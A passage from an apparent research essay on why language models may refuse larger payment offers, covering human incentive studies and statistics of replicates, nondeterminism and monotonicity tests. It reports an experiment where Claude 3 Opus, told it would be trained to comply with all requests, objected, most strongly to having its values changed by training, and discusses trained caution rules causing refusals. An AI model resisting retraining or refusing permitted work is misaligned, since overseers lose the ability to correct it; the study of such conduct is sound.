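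Compensation doesn't always backfire, even for nuclear waste. In a randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced free riding, in which people accept the benefits of nuclear energy but not the waste. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a Swiss survey in which 71% agreed with rewarding the host region, as long as the reward was not excessive.

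Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found a similar break between no payment and a small one. The working-paper version, *Pay Enough* (1998), describes two experiments. In the first, 160 students in Haifa answered 50 questions from a psychometric test. All got a fixed fee of 60 shekels, and three of the four groups were also paid for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
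|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In the second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs raised 239 shekels on average, pairs who kept 1% raised 154, and pairs who kept 10% raised 219.

The evidence for this well-known result is not strong. The drop in performance from no payment to the smallest payment had a p-value of 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second. Much of the drop came from people who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students offered the smallest payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 unpaid students, and excluding these students made the difference insignificant. This is relevant to offer experiments because giving up on a task resembles refusing it.

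Neither experiment showed a significant fall between two positive payments, so they don't explain why anyone would refuse $10,000 after accepting $1,000. They do suggest that acceptance may fall between an unpaid request and a $1 offer. A sequence that starts at $1 can't show this effect, because every offer in it is already a trade.

This third mechanism may also depend on what people infer from the offer. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the explanation that Gneezy and Rustichini favoured, in which participants infer the purpose of the activity from the payment rule. On this account, participants who are offered no rate per answer conclude that the fixed fee already covers their effort. Huffman notes that in many proposed explanations of this kind, workers infer something about the employer's private information. People offering the payment seem to overlook such inferences. When Gneezy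 and Rustichini let 53 students profit from another person's correct answers, 46 gave up part of their earnings to pay that person 0.1 shekels per answer. An experimenter who assumes that acceptance rises with the offer also overlooks what people may infer from it.

A payment can do more than displace a motive when a moral commitment is at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required a painful concession, such as giving up land or sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A random third of each sample saw only this deal, another third saw it with an added material benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The material benefits included $1,000 a year for each Palestinian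 family for ten years, and $1 billion a year for Israel for a century.

The effect of the benefit depended on whether people treated the issue as sacred, meaning they would not trade it away however much their people gained. By this test, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about land. The added benefit increased outrage and support for violent opposition among absolutists but reduced both among the rest. A symbolic concession lowered absolutists' outrage, and among the students it roughly halved the odds of intense anger.

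Suspicion probably doesn't explain the difference, because symbolic concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed. The result therefore supports a separate explanation, that the payment itself offends people. But Ginges and colleagues compared a benefit with no benefit rather than small benefits with large ones, and they measured anger rather than acceptance. The finding is also more relevant to experiments that offer a model money to act against a principle than to those that offer it money for a tedious task, which hardly involves a sacred value.

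### Evidence from language models

The evidence from models is thinner and mostly indirect. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* varied the sum to be split from 20 to 200,000 rupees and measured proposals rather than acceptances. Each stake covered two conditions, one in which the model started with no money and one in which it already had 493 rupees, with 150 calls to each model per condition. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew, but this may reveal little about its sensitivity to stakes, because its offers were close to the minimum from the start, at about 1 rupee out of 20 and 3 out of 200. Human proposers in an earlier experiment with the same instructions offered an average of 24% at 20 rupees and 12% at 20,000.

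Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 40% in all 300 calls at 2,000 rupees and 30% in all 300 at 20,000, but its average rose back to 35% at 200,000. Sampling noise cannot produce this pattern. The prompt began by telling the model to respond as a human would, and a second version repeated this instruction at the end. With the repetition, Sonnet 4.5 offered 30% in all 1,500 calls, whatever the stake. Perfect agreement between repeated calls therefore did not guarantee that offers would vary with the stake in the same way after a small change in wording.

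The study also contains a hint of the first mechanism. One of its examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning includes the possibility that the experiment is testing obedience to the advice in the instructions. But the stake was 20 rupees, the smallest used, so a large sum cannot have prompted that reasoning.

Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, Anthropic's model welfare lead, studied real offers in 2025. They told Claude 3 Opus, a model now several generations old, that Anthropic was training it to comply with every request, which conflicted with its tendency to refuse harmful ones. The model could object by including a set phrase in its answer, and it did so 85% of the time. When they removed the conflicting objective, it objected in only about 0.5% of calls.

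Greenblatt's conclusion that payment had little effect seems right. The objection rate was 94.0% when the prompt included a promise to pass objections to Fish, who could act on them, and 87.9% when it also included a promise of at least $2,000 to spend on the model's interests. That is a drop of 6.1 percentage points, but three other comparisons with different wordings gave changes of −1.1, +2.7 and −1.9 points, although two of those added contact with Fish along with the money.

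He suggests that $2,000 may have been too little, and that the sum might even imply that the company cares little about the model's preferences. Claude may also have had no strong preference for money. Another possible reason is that each further objecting copy of the model added half as much as the one before, up to a total of $4,000. After ten objections, one more would add about $2, so a copy that expected many others to object had almost no financial reason to join them.

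Greenblatt and Fish kept their promises partly to set a precedent for later deals. The precedent could raise *q* for future models that learn of it, but it could not affect calls that had already ended. They did not vary how believable the promise was, so the experiment cannot show whether doubts about payment made the model less willing to accept the offer.

Fish's follow-up conversations contain the clearest statement of the third mechanism. At temperature 0, Claude 3 Opus worried about "a transactional dynamic around me raising ethical objections" and said it would rather not claim the budget. At temperature 1, it mostly proposed charities and research projects for the money. Because the explanation changed with temperature, it is weak evidence of what drove the objections.

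The threats in the same experiment come closer to a reversal than the payment does. Greenblatt told Claude in some prompts that Anthropic would not train on an interaction in which it objected, and in others that Anthropic might or would do so. In the harshest version, training would give objections a low rating, to produce a model that does not object. Greenblatt tested these consequences with two wordings of the invitation to object, one about strong objections to the instructions and the other about goals that differ from Anthropic's.

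| Stated consequence of objecting | Objection rate, first wording | Objection rate, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the interaction | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| Possible training | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Certain training against objections | 92.5% | 88.6% |

Fish found that Claude often objected most strongly to having its values changed by training. A model that wanted to avoid such training should have objected less when objecting would lead to it, but Claude objected more with both wordings. One of Greenblatt's hypotheses is that the threat of training made the whole situation more objectionable, which outweighed the strategic reason to stay quiet. Another is that Claude was following a moral rule that takes little account of consequences. He also leaves open the possibility that Claude was incoherent, and the order of the two training conditions did change with the wording.

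Many of Claude's objections read like standard refusals of harmful requests, which fits the fourth mechanism. The same model's uneven refusals in the pain experiment by Keeling and colleagues suggest that a trained rule need not closely follow the size of the stakes. A rule that responds to particular words or sums could produce a dip anywhere in a sequence.

### Whether the view could be wrong

Critics can object that this view excuses any pattern after the fact. If a model refuses $10,000, the offer looked suspicious, and if it accepts, the offer looked fine. The formula allows this. Given an observed acceptance rate *p*, a researcher can solve for the belief that would produce it:

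*q*(*x*) = (*c* + *s* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))) / *v*(*x*).

Whenever the result lies between zero and one, the fit is perfect and shows nothing about what the model expected.

The first section's invented example, in which the model accepted $10,000 three times out of five and $100,000 five times out of five, shows how easy this is. With the values of *v*, *c* and *s* used above, a 60% acceptance rate at $10,000 requires *q* = 0.41. If suspicion then levels off and *q* is still 0.41 at $100,000, the payment's greater value raises the acceptance rate to 85%, and the model would accept five times in a row 45% of the time. The account fits the dip and the recovery, but many other accounts with a freely chosen *q* would fit them too.

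The view can be tested if it predicts where the dip will occur and what will remove it. The reversal should recur at the same offer in fresh calls and in paraphrases of the prompt. If the dip moves from $10,000 to $1,000 when the wording changes, that suggests the phrasing caused it. The location should also depend on what is normal for the task, because $10,000 is an unusual price for an hour of data entry but not for a new roof.

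Second, the reversal should shrink when the offer becomes more credible, for example when the prompt names a payer with a record of honouring such deals and states that an independent party already holds the money. The human experiments on explanations support this prediction, but it applies mainly when the model suspects a trick. If the model instead infers that the task must be dangerous, proof that the payer will hand over $10,000 could strengthen that inference.

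Third, the reversal should disappear when a visible random draw sets the amount. Suppose the prompt lists six sums, states that a die roll will pick one, and then gives the result. If the die picks $10,000, the payer didn't choose that sum, so it isn't evidence about the payer's motives or the task. The comparison prompt should show the same list but have the payer choose, so that only the source of the amount differs.

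The mechanisms make different predictions for these changes:

| Mechanism | Where acceptance falls | More credible payment | Amount set by a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected trick or test | Above normal pay for the task | Dip shrinks | Dip shrinks or vanishes |
| Task inferred to be worse | Above normal pay for the task | Dip stays or grows | Dip vanishes |
| Duty becomes a trade | Usually between no payment and the first payment | Dip stays | Dip mostly stays |
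| Trained rule of caution | At sums or words that trigger the rule | Dip mostly stays | Dip stays |

Choosing the amount by a draw may not remove the model's suspicion, because the model learns of the draw from the same prompt as the offer and may doubt both. It may also doubt that the payer has $10,000, however the amount was chosen. If the dip disappears under the draw but not in the comparison prompt, that is good evidence that the model was responding to what the amount implied. If the dip persists with both the draw and the more credible payment, suspicion is probably the wrong explanation, and a defender of this view would have to show that a trained rule or an objection to being paid caused the refusals.

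## What disagreement between replicates can and cannot show

Three replicates of a prompt agree only if the model accepts all three times or refuses all three times. If it accepts with probability *p* in each independent call, the three fail to agree with probability

1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*).

If a model chooses an offer with probability *p*, three independent replicates will give mixed answers 75% of the time at *p* = 0.5 and 27% of the time even at *p* = 0.9. Mixed answers are therefore only weak evidence against a strong preference. Matching answers are also weak evidence for one, because all three replicates agree 73% of the time at *p* = 0.9 and 25% of the time at *p* = 0.5, a likelihood ratio of less than 3 to 1.

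Mixed answers also become more likely as the researcher makes more calls. With 20 replicates at *p* = 0.9, the chance of mixed answers is 88%. The proportion of replicate pairs that disagree is a better measure because its expected value is 2*p*(1 − *p*) regardless of the number of calls. For *k* acceptances in *n* calls, this proportion is 2*k*(*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or 60% for three acceptances in five.

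### Where the variation comes from

When a model answers in one token at a temperature well above zero, nearly all the variation between replicates comes from the random draw of that token. When it reasons first, the draws within the reasoning matter as well. If *pᵣ* is the probability of accepting after a particular reasoning text *r*, the variance of a single answer splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = E[*pᵣ*(1 − *pᵣ*)] + Var(*pᵣ*).

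The variance between replicates comes partly from the final draw of the answer and partly from differences in the reasoning before it. If a model accepts 70% of the time overall, but each reasoning text makes its answer 98% certain one way or the other, the final draw accounts for only about 9% of the variance. A researcher can estimate this split by keeping the reasoning fixed and resampling only the answer.

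Raising the temperature does not always make choices measurably noisier. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) had models choose which of several insurance claims to prioritise, with about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, and estimated how closely the choices followed expected utility. GPT-4o's choices followed it less closely as the temperature rose, while a Claude model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text, but a Claude Sonnet 4 model in the configuration file) showed no clear trend. The study attributes the contrast to the difference between the models, but the estimate for Claude is too imprecise to settle this. A direct comparison gave an 82% probability that GPT-4o's trend declined more steeply than Claude's.

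Claude's estimated sensitivity to expected utility was about the same at temperature 0 as at 0.8, even though temperature 0 removes random sampling. Much of what the fitted model treats as noise therefore probably has another source, such as a utility formula that leaves out something Claude responds to.

Replicates can differ even at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and that the size of the batch can change the order of addition. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times. *The Token Not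 Taken* (2026) points out that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch even though users can't control which batch their request joins.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then, for Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

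A one-token answer to an offer is much less likely to change between runs than a long text, because only one token can change. That token changes only if "accept" and "refuse" have nearly equal scores, the condition that *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) identifies for such flips. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the changes in probability by running four open-weight models 50 times per setting alongside other prompts. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

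The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains this pattern. A small change Δ in the log-odds of accepting changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. If Δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.1%. Server noise therefore matters most near the threshold. Even there, it is small compared with the random draw at temperature 1.

Replicates can also disagree because servers often save the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied these differences by sending requests one at a time, so that batching could not vary. Offer sequences seem likely to show such differences, since their prompts are usually identical up to the sum of money.

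The company may also change the model or its software during the experiment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and a "system_fingerprint" field that helps users track changes. If a researcher finishes all the $1,000 calls before starting the $10,000 calls, an update between the two sets could produce an apparent reversal. Mixing the order of the offers avoids this, because any change then affects them all about equally.

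### Repeats at temperature zero

Adding calls reduces sampling noise only if each call makes a new random draw. At temperature 0, ten calls mostly repeat the same calculation. If server noise typically shifts the log-odds of accepting by 0.05, a model with log-odds of 0.2 would accept on virtually every call at temperature 0, but only 55% of the time at temperature 1.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) overstate what this kind of stability shows. They ranked the values of 24 models at temperature 0, and argue that the rankings reflect "genuine model propensities" because they are stable across identical runs. But a model that always picked option A because of its position would be just as stable. Their use of five wordings for each comparison is better evidence, because an accident of phrasing is less likely to recur in all five.

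The usual correction for correlated observations shows how little the repeats add. If answers to the same prompt have correlation *ρ*, then *n* repeats are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations for estimating how a model responds across prompts of that kind. At *ρ* = 0.9, ten repeats are worth 1.1 observations, and at *ρ* = 1 they are worth exactly one.

This affects Ajavi and colleagues' value ladders, which used ten calls in each option order at temperature 0. Apart from rare flips, a model answering without reasoning gives the same answer to all ten calls, so an outcome's win rate can be only 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether it wins in neither order, one or both. One call in each order would usually have given the same result. If the rate falls from 100% at one tier to 50% at the next, a standard test comparing 20 wins out of 20 with 10 out of 20 gives a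 p-value below 0.001. With one call in each order, the comparison is two wins out of two with one out of two, which the test cannot distinguish from chance. The change is real for those exact prompts, but the extra repeats don't show that it would occur with others.

### Why one prompt cannot identify the cause

Even with independent calls at temperature 1, repeating a single yes-or-no prompt can reveal only *p*. Suppose that a model accepts an offer 70% of the time. At least three accounts fit:

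- The model values the offer more than it dislikes the task, and a random error reverses its answer in 30% of calls.
- In 70% of calls the model draws a preference that always accepts the offer, and in the rest it draws one that always refuses.
- The model deliberately randomises, accepting with probability 70%.

Under each account, a particular series of *n* answers with *k* acceptances has probability

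0.7*ᵏ* · 0.3*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*.

Two replicates disagree 42% of the time and three fail to agree 63% of the time, whichever account is true. Any given series of answers has the same probability under all three accounts, so no statistic computed from the answers can distinguish them, and a million more calls would only estimate the 70% more precisely. Reading the log-odds can't distinguish them either, because it only gives *p* without the sampling noise.

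The accounts make different predictions only when whatever produced one answer also affects another. Suppose a model accepts each of two offers, $1,000 and $10,000, in 70% of calls, and a researcher asks about both in the same call. If each call draws one preference, under which the model either accepts both offers or refuses both, it accepts both 70% of the time. If independent errors affect each answer, it accepts both only 49% of the time.

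Asking both questions in one conversation, however, lets the model copy its first answer. Song and colleagues' experiment shows that a record of earlier choices can change later ones, although it didn't isolate copying. People also seem to reuse earlier answers. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) timed people answering the same difficult question three times in a row. The median was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the others, about as long as it took to move the mouse. Matching answers in one conversation may therefore come from a shared preference, copying or both.

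A researcher can prevent the model from directly copying one answer into another by duplicating a conversation before any answer appears and asking a different question in each copy. Both answers then follow the same earlier text, but this links them only if that text influences which preference the model expresses. If the model instead samples a preference while answering, it does so separately in each copy.

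### The true-and-error model

Psychologists who study people have a standard way to use linked answers. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes an experiment divided into blocks. In each block, participants answer the same question twice, with many other questions in between. Under the true-and-error model, a person has one true preference throughout a block but may have a different one in the next. Each answer has a probability *e*, below one half, of being an error, and the errors are independent.

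Let *π* be the probability that the person's true preference in a block is to accept. The possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

P(accept, accept) = *π*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *π*)*e*²

P(refuse, refuse) = *πe*² + (1 − *π*)(1 − *e*)²

P(accept, refuse) = P(refuse, accept) = *e*(1 − *e*)

The two answers disagree when exactly one is an error, so the disagreement rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*), whatever the value of *π*. If *d* is the observed rate, then

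*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2.

A disagreement rate of 18% gives *e* = 0.1.

Two of Birnbaum's invented datasets show what the second answer adds. In both, a person chooses option B over option A 60% of the time.

| Answers to the repeated question | One true preference, *e* = 0.40 | True preference varies, *e* = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| B both times | 36% | 50% |
| One of each | 48% | 20% |
| A both times | 16% | 30% |

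In the first dataset, the person always prefers B but makes many errors. In the second, the person's true preference is B in 63% of blocks and A in the rest. The overall choice rate is the same in both, but answers within a block agree much more often in the second.

The same method can help determine whether a reversal is an error. Suppose a researcher asks about $1,000 and $10,000 in two passes with the same true preferences, and *e* is 0.1 for both offers. If the true preference is to accept both, errors produce the reversal (accepting $1,000 and refusing $10,000) in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of passes, and in both passes 0.09² = 0.81% of the time. These figures are the same if the true preference is to refuse both, and lower if it is to accept only $10,000. So no mixture of monotonic preferences can produce the reversal in both passes more than 0.81% of the time. If the reversal is the true preference,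 it appears in both passes (0.9 × 0.9)² = 66% of the time.

Overall acceptance rates can hide reversals within individual passes. If a model accepted $1,000 but rejected $10,000 in half of its passes, and did the opposite in the other half, its acceptance rate would be 50% at both offers, and the acceptance curve would show no reversal. Birnbaum makes the same criticism of tests for intransitive preferences that use only overall choice rates, including those of Regenwetter and colleagues. In one of his invented examples, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 8 blocks, and has the opposite preferences in the other 12. Every block contains a cycle, but the overall rates satisfy the triangle inequality and so fit a mixture of transitive orderings.

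People sometimes change their preferences between blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra found some people who reversed their choices on all 20 problems from one block to another, which would be extremely unlikely if every answer were an independent draw with fixed probabilities. But fitting the model to one person takes many answers. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) asked each person to make every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions.

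### Where its assumptions fail for language models

The main difficulty is that fresh calls have no equivalent of a block, within which replicates share a true preference. If the model draws a preference separately in each call, two replicates disagree at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of accepting, whatever produced the answers. An 18% rate then shows only that the model accepts either 90% or 10% of the time. Calling the rarer answer an error is an assumption, because the rate would be the same if the model truly preferred that answer in 10% of calls.

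Fresh calls also make one of the model's tests useless. In people, the model fails if one kind of switch is more common than the other, for example when a person switches from A to B in 25 of 100 blocks and from B to A in only 5. But fresh calls with the same prompt are interchangeable, so accepting and then refusing is as likely as refusing and then accepting under any explanation. The test becomes informative if the second version of the question swaps the option labels, as Birnbaum suggests for the response buttons, because a bias towards one label would then make one kind of switch more common.

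Putting both questions in one conversation restores the link but lets the model copy its first answer. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the time and, when it sees the question again, copies its first answer half the time and otherwise answers afresh. It accepts twice in 59.5% of conversations, refuses twice in 19.5%, and disagrees with itself in 10.5% in each direction. A true-and-error model with *e* ≈ 0.12 and *π* ≈ 0.76 gives the same percentages. A researcher who fitted it would report two stable preferences with a low error rate, although the model had only a 70% chance of accepting and a 50% chance of copying its first answer. Filler questions help people forget an earlier answer, but they may not help here because that answer remains in the text the model reads.

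Errors may also not be independent, because any bias from the wording of the $10,000 prompt recurs in every pass. A repeated reversal is therefore good evidence against an accident of token sampling, but not against an effect of wording. At temperature 0, it isn't evidence against a near-tie either, because the same small gap in the scores would usually produce the same answer in both passes.

The basic model assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A safety habit that sometimes triggers a refusal breaks this assumption, because it turns acceptances into refusals but not the reverse. More general versions let the error rate depend on the true preference, but asking a single question twice doesn't provide enough data to estimate their additional parameters.

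### Indifference and deliberate variation

Some disagreement may be neither error nor a change of preference. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students to choose between lotteries and repeated the questions. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the same question came three times in a row, and the students had been told that it would, 71% still gave different answers at least once.

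Participants varied their consecutive answers almost entirely on questions with no obvious best answer. One such question was a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid between 32 and 56. Differences in expected utility explained little of the variation, so closeness in value does not fully explain it. When asked afterwards, 79% of the participants who had varied their answers said they did it on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify, and only one cited indifference. In a separate test, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide.

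Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomisation is the main cause. This conclusion assumes that a person's tastes don't fluctuate between consecutive answers, which they acknowledge they cannot test with their data. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) repeated the experiment with 109 students and different lotteries. Participants varied their answers in 20% of cases on easy questions and 27% on hard ones when the repeats were consecutive, compared with 34% and 38% when the repeats were spread out. The lower rates for consecutive repeats suggest that inattention or forgetting causes some but not all of the variation. Unlike the original study, this one found frequent variation on easy questions, though one of its "easy" pairs had lotteries with the same expected value.

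A person who expects the same question three times can hedge by varying the answers, as participants described. This would be hard for a model to do across fresh calls, because it doesn't know about the other calls unless the prompt mentions them. It could still treat the choice as a toss-up and leave it to token sampling. Offering a coin flip as a third option, as Agranov and Ortoleva did, would give the model a way to express that the choice is a toss-up.

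A forced choice hides cases in which a model would answer "equal" or "depends" if those options were available. Mahajan and colleagues tested how models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two ways. Models chose which of two values should generally take priority. They also chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and the researchers inferred a ranking from the values behind each action. Some versions allowed only the two main answers, while others also offered "equal" and "depends". When these were offered, models chose them in 48% to 100% of the direct comparisons between values.

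Adding neutral options also changed how well the two rankings matched. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tasks forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers and the researchers excluded those answers from the ranking. This suggests that many forced answers reflected little or no preference and obscured stronger preferences. But when both tasks allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. The dilemmas then yielded too few decisive answers for reliable rankings, so this drop is not good evidence that the models' values conflict with their choices.

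A neutral answer doesn't always mean indifference. Someone with a clear preference in every particular case could still reasonably answer "depends" when asked whether privacy should generally come before truthfulness. A model may also answer "depends" because it was trained to avoid controversial positions. An offer experiment should keep the two neutral options separate, because "equal" suggests that the payment roughly balances the task, while "depends" may mean that the model's choice would change with who is paying and why.

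Where the neutral answers fall in the offer sequence also helps to interpret them. If they express indifference, "equal" should be most common near the threshold and rare at both ends. If a model chooses a neutral option as often at $1 and $100,000 as at the sums in between, a general habit of avoiding commitment is more likely. Many "depends" answers at $10,000 but few at $1,000 would suggest that the larger sum raised a question left open in the prompt, as the suspicion account predicts. Some models choose neutral options almost every time, so a researcher also needs forced-choice calls at the same offers to estimate the acceptance curve.

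## How many reversals chance alone produces

Before asking what caused a reversal, a researcher has to check that there is anything to explain. Suppose a model accepts each of two offers with a true probability of 0.5, and the researcher makes five calls at each. The two counts tie with probability

Σ*ₖ* [C(5, *k*)/32]² = 252/1024 = 24.6%,

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to get *k* acceptances in five calls. By symmetry, each offer scores lower in half of the remaining cases, so the better offer scores strictly lower 37.7% of the time.

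Extra calls make such reversals smaller but not rarer. With 50 calls at each offer, ties are less common and the better offer scores lower 46% of the time. With five calls, every reversal is at least 20 percentage points, while with 50 calls a reversal that large happens only 2.8% of the time. Where the true curve is flat, a test that counts reversals regardless of size therefore gets worse as the number of calls at each offer increases.

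Reversals are less common where the true acceptance rate rises with the offer. If the true rates for two neighbouring offers are 80% and 90%, the better offer scores lower in 17% of experiments with five calls per offer. But a sequence contains several neighbouring pairs, which makes at least one reversal more likely. If a model accepted each of six offers half the time, 98% of experiments with five calls per offer would show at least one reversal.

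### Testing the invented data

The first section's invented model accepted 0, 1, 4, 5, 3 and 5 times out of five as the offer rose from $1 to $100,000. The apparent reversal is the fall from five acceptances at $1,000 to three at $10,000. Given two refusals in these ten calls, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that both would occur at $10,000 by chance. There are 45 ways to place two refusals among ten calls, and 10 of them put both at $10,000, so the one-sided p-value is 0.22. Even this p-value overstates the evidence for a reversal, because the researcher picked the largest fall after seeing the data.

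A test of the whole curve avoids this problem. It starts with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Wherever a better offer has a lower rate than the offer before it, the method replaces both rates with their average, and repeats this until no falls remain. Here it averages the 100% at $1,000 and the 60% at $10,000 to 80%. The rate at $100 was already 80%, so the fitted curve is 0%, 20%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 100%.

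The next step measures how much worse this curve fits than the raw rates do. If *p̂ᵢ* is the observed rate at offer *i*, *p̃ᵢ* the fitted rate and *nᵢ* the number of calls, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

*D* = 2 Σ*ᵢ* *nᵢ* [*p̂ᵢ* ln(*p̂ᵢ*/*p̃ᵢ*) + (1 − *p̂ᵢ*) ln((1 − *p̂ᵢ*)/(1 − *p̃ᵢ*))].

Only the two pooled offers contribute. The sum is 1.116 for $1,000 and 0.523 for $10,000, which gives *D* = 3.28.

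The standard chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is the wrong one for this number. It would give a p-value of 0.07, or 0.035 if the researcher halved it because only falls count. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018) explain in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* that the usual theory for this statistic holds when the hypothesis is that some quantities are equal, but not when it is that they come in a certain order.

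In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher treats the fitted curve as the truth, simulates many data sets from it with five calls per offer, refits each one, and counts how often *D* is at least 3.28. With so few calls, the researcher can enumerate the outcomes instead of simulating them. *D* reaches 3.28 in about 21% of data sets, and nearly two thirds contain a reversal of some size, even though the fitted curve never falls. The dip at $10,000 in the invented data is therefore unremarkable.

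More than half of that 21% comes from data sets where *D* exactly equals the observed value. A program that fails to count these ties because of rounding error would give 9%. A bootstrap restricted to $1,000 and $10,000 also gives about 9%, because it leaves out the other places where a fall could have appeared.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same kind of test on real answers from language models. They ordered six models from weakest to strongest, asked each the same question 20 times, and tested whether the rate of correct answers ever fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would explain. Because a fitted curve is only an estimate, they simulated from 217 monotonic curves and kept the largest p-value, which sets a stricter standard for calling a reversal real. If the true acceptance rate in the invented example were 80% at all six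 offers, a *D* of 3.28 or more would occur in at least 38% of experiments, although a constant rate is hard to believe for a model that refused $1 all five times.

Even by this standard, many of the reversals Hu and colleagues found were too large to be explained by chance. With one family of models, the test flagged 8% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and 56% of those in a set of graduate-level science questions, where chance should produce about 5% at most. When they inspected examples of flagged questions, they found wrong reference answers and duplicate options. A reversal flagged in an offer experiment may likewise come from a flaw in the prompt, so the researcher should reread the prompt before theorising about the model. The method suits offers better than benchmarks in one respect, because the order of sums of money is already known, whereas Hu and colleagues had to estimate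 the order of their models from the same answers they were testing.

### Trend tests ask a different question

Many studies report that a model's acceptance rate rises significantly with the offer. They usually test this with the slope of a logistic curve or with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which compares every answer at a lower offer with every answer at a higher one and counts how often the answer at the higher offer is more favorable. Both methods test the hypothesis that the acceptance rate is the same at every offer, and reject it if the rates rise overall. The likelihood-ratio test in *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) likewise tests a constant against a monotonic change. Detecting a reversal requires a test that can reject the hypothesis that the curve is monotonic. *Central limit theorems for the Lₚ-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018) provides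 one, using a bootstrap to decide how large a departure from monotonicity is needed to reject it.

The invented data show how far apart the two can be. The second row of this table changes one number, so the model refuses $10,000 every time.

| Acceptances at $10,000 | p-value, trend test | p-value, monotonicity test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

A model that always accepts $1,000 and never accepts $10,000 still shows a significant upward trend in acceptance, because it refuses the smallest sums and accepts the largest. A significant trend is therefore evidence that the size of the offer matters, but not that acceptance never falls as the offer grows.

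A model that accepts every offer, or refuses every offer, passes any test of monotonicity even though its answers show no trend. A researcher who wants to claim an orderly response to the offer therefore needs both a significant trend and no significant fall.

### Bayes factors for an ordered curve

A p-value can count against a monotonic curve but never in favour of one. A Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data, can do both. Sarafoglou, van der Heijden and colleagues (2018), in *Combine Statistical Thinking With Scientific Practice*, describe a simple recipe that they taught to psychology undergraduates. The researcher starts with a prior distribution for each rate, updates it with the counts, and draws many sets of rates from before and after the update. The Bayes factor for unrestricted rates over ordered ones is then

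BF = (share of prior draws in the right order) / (share of posterior draws in the right order).

Suppose that, before seeing the data, we treat every acceptance rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the true acceptance rate is higher at $10,000 than at $1,000 is then one half before the data and one in eleven after. The odds that the true rate fell are therefore 10 to 1, which sounds like strong evidence, although the same ten calls gave a Fisher p-value of 0.22.

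Using all six offers leads to the opposite conclusion, with the data favouring the ordered curve by about 11 to 1. About 1.5% of posterior draws put the six rates in the right order, compared with only one in 720 prior draws. The ordered curve correctly predicts refusals at $1 and acceptances at $100,000, and this outweighs its failure to predict the dip. A Bayes factor for a whole sequence can therefore miss a local fall, much as a trend test can.

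A fairer comparison is between the fully ordered curve and one that differs only in the suspected dip. The invented data favour the hypothesis that $10,000 ranks between $100 and $1,000, with everything else in order, over the fully ordered curve by about 4 to 1. But the researcher chose that dip after seeing the data. If the hypothesis is only that some neighbouring pair is out of order, with all five pairs equally likely, the Bayes factor drops to about 1. The data then give no reason to shift belief toward either hypothesis, which seems to me the right conclusion from 30 calls.

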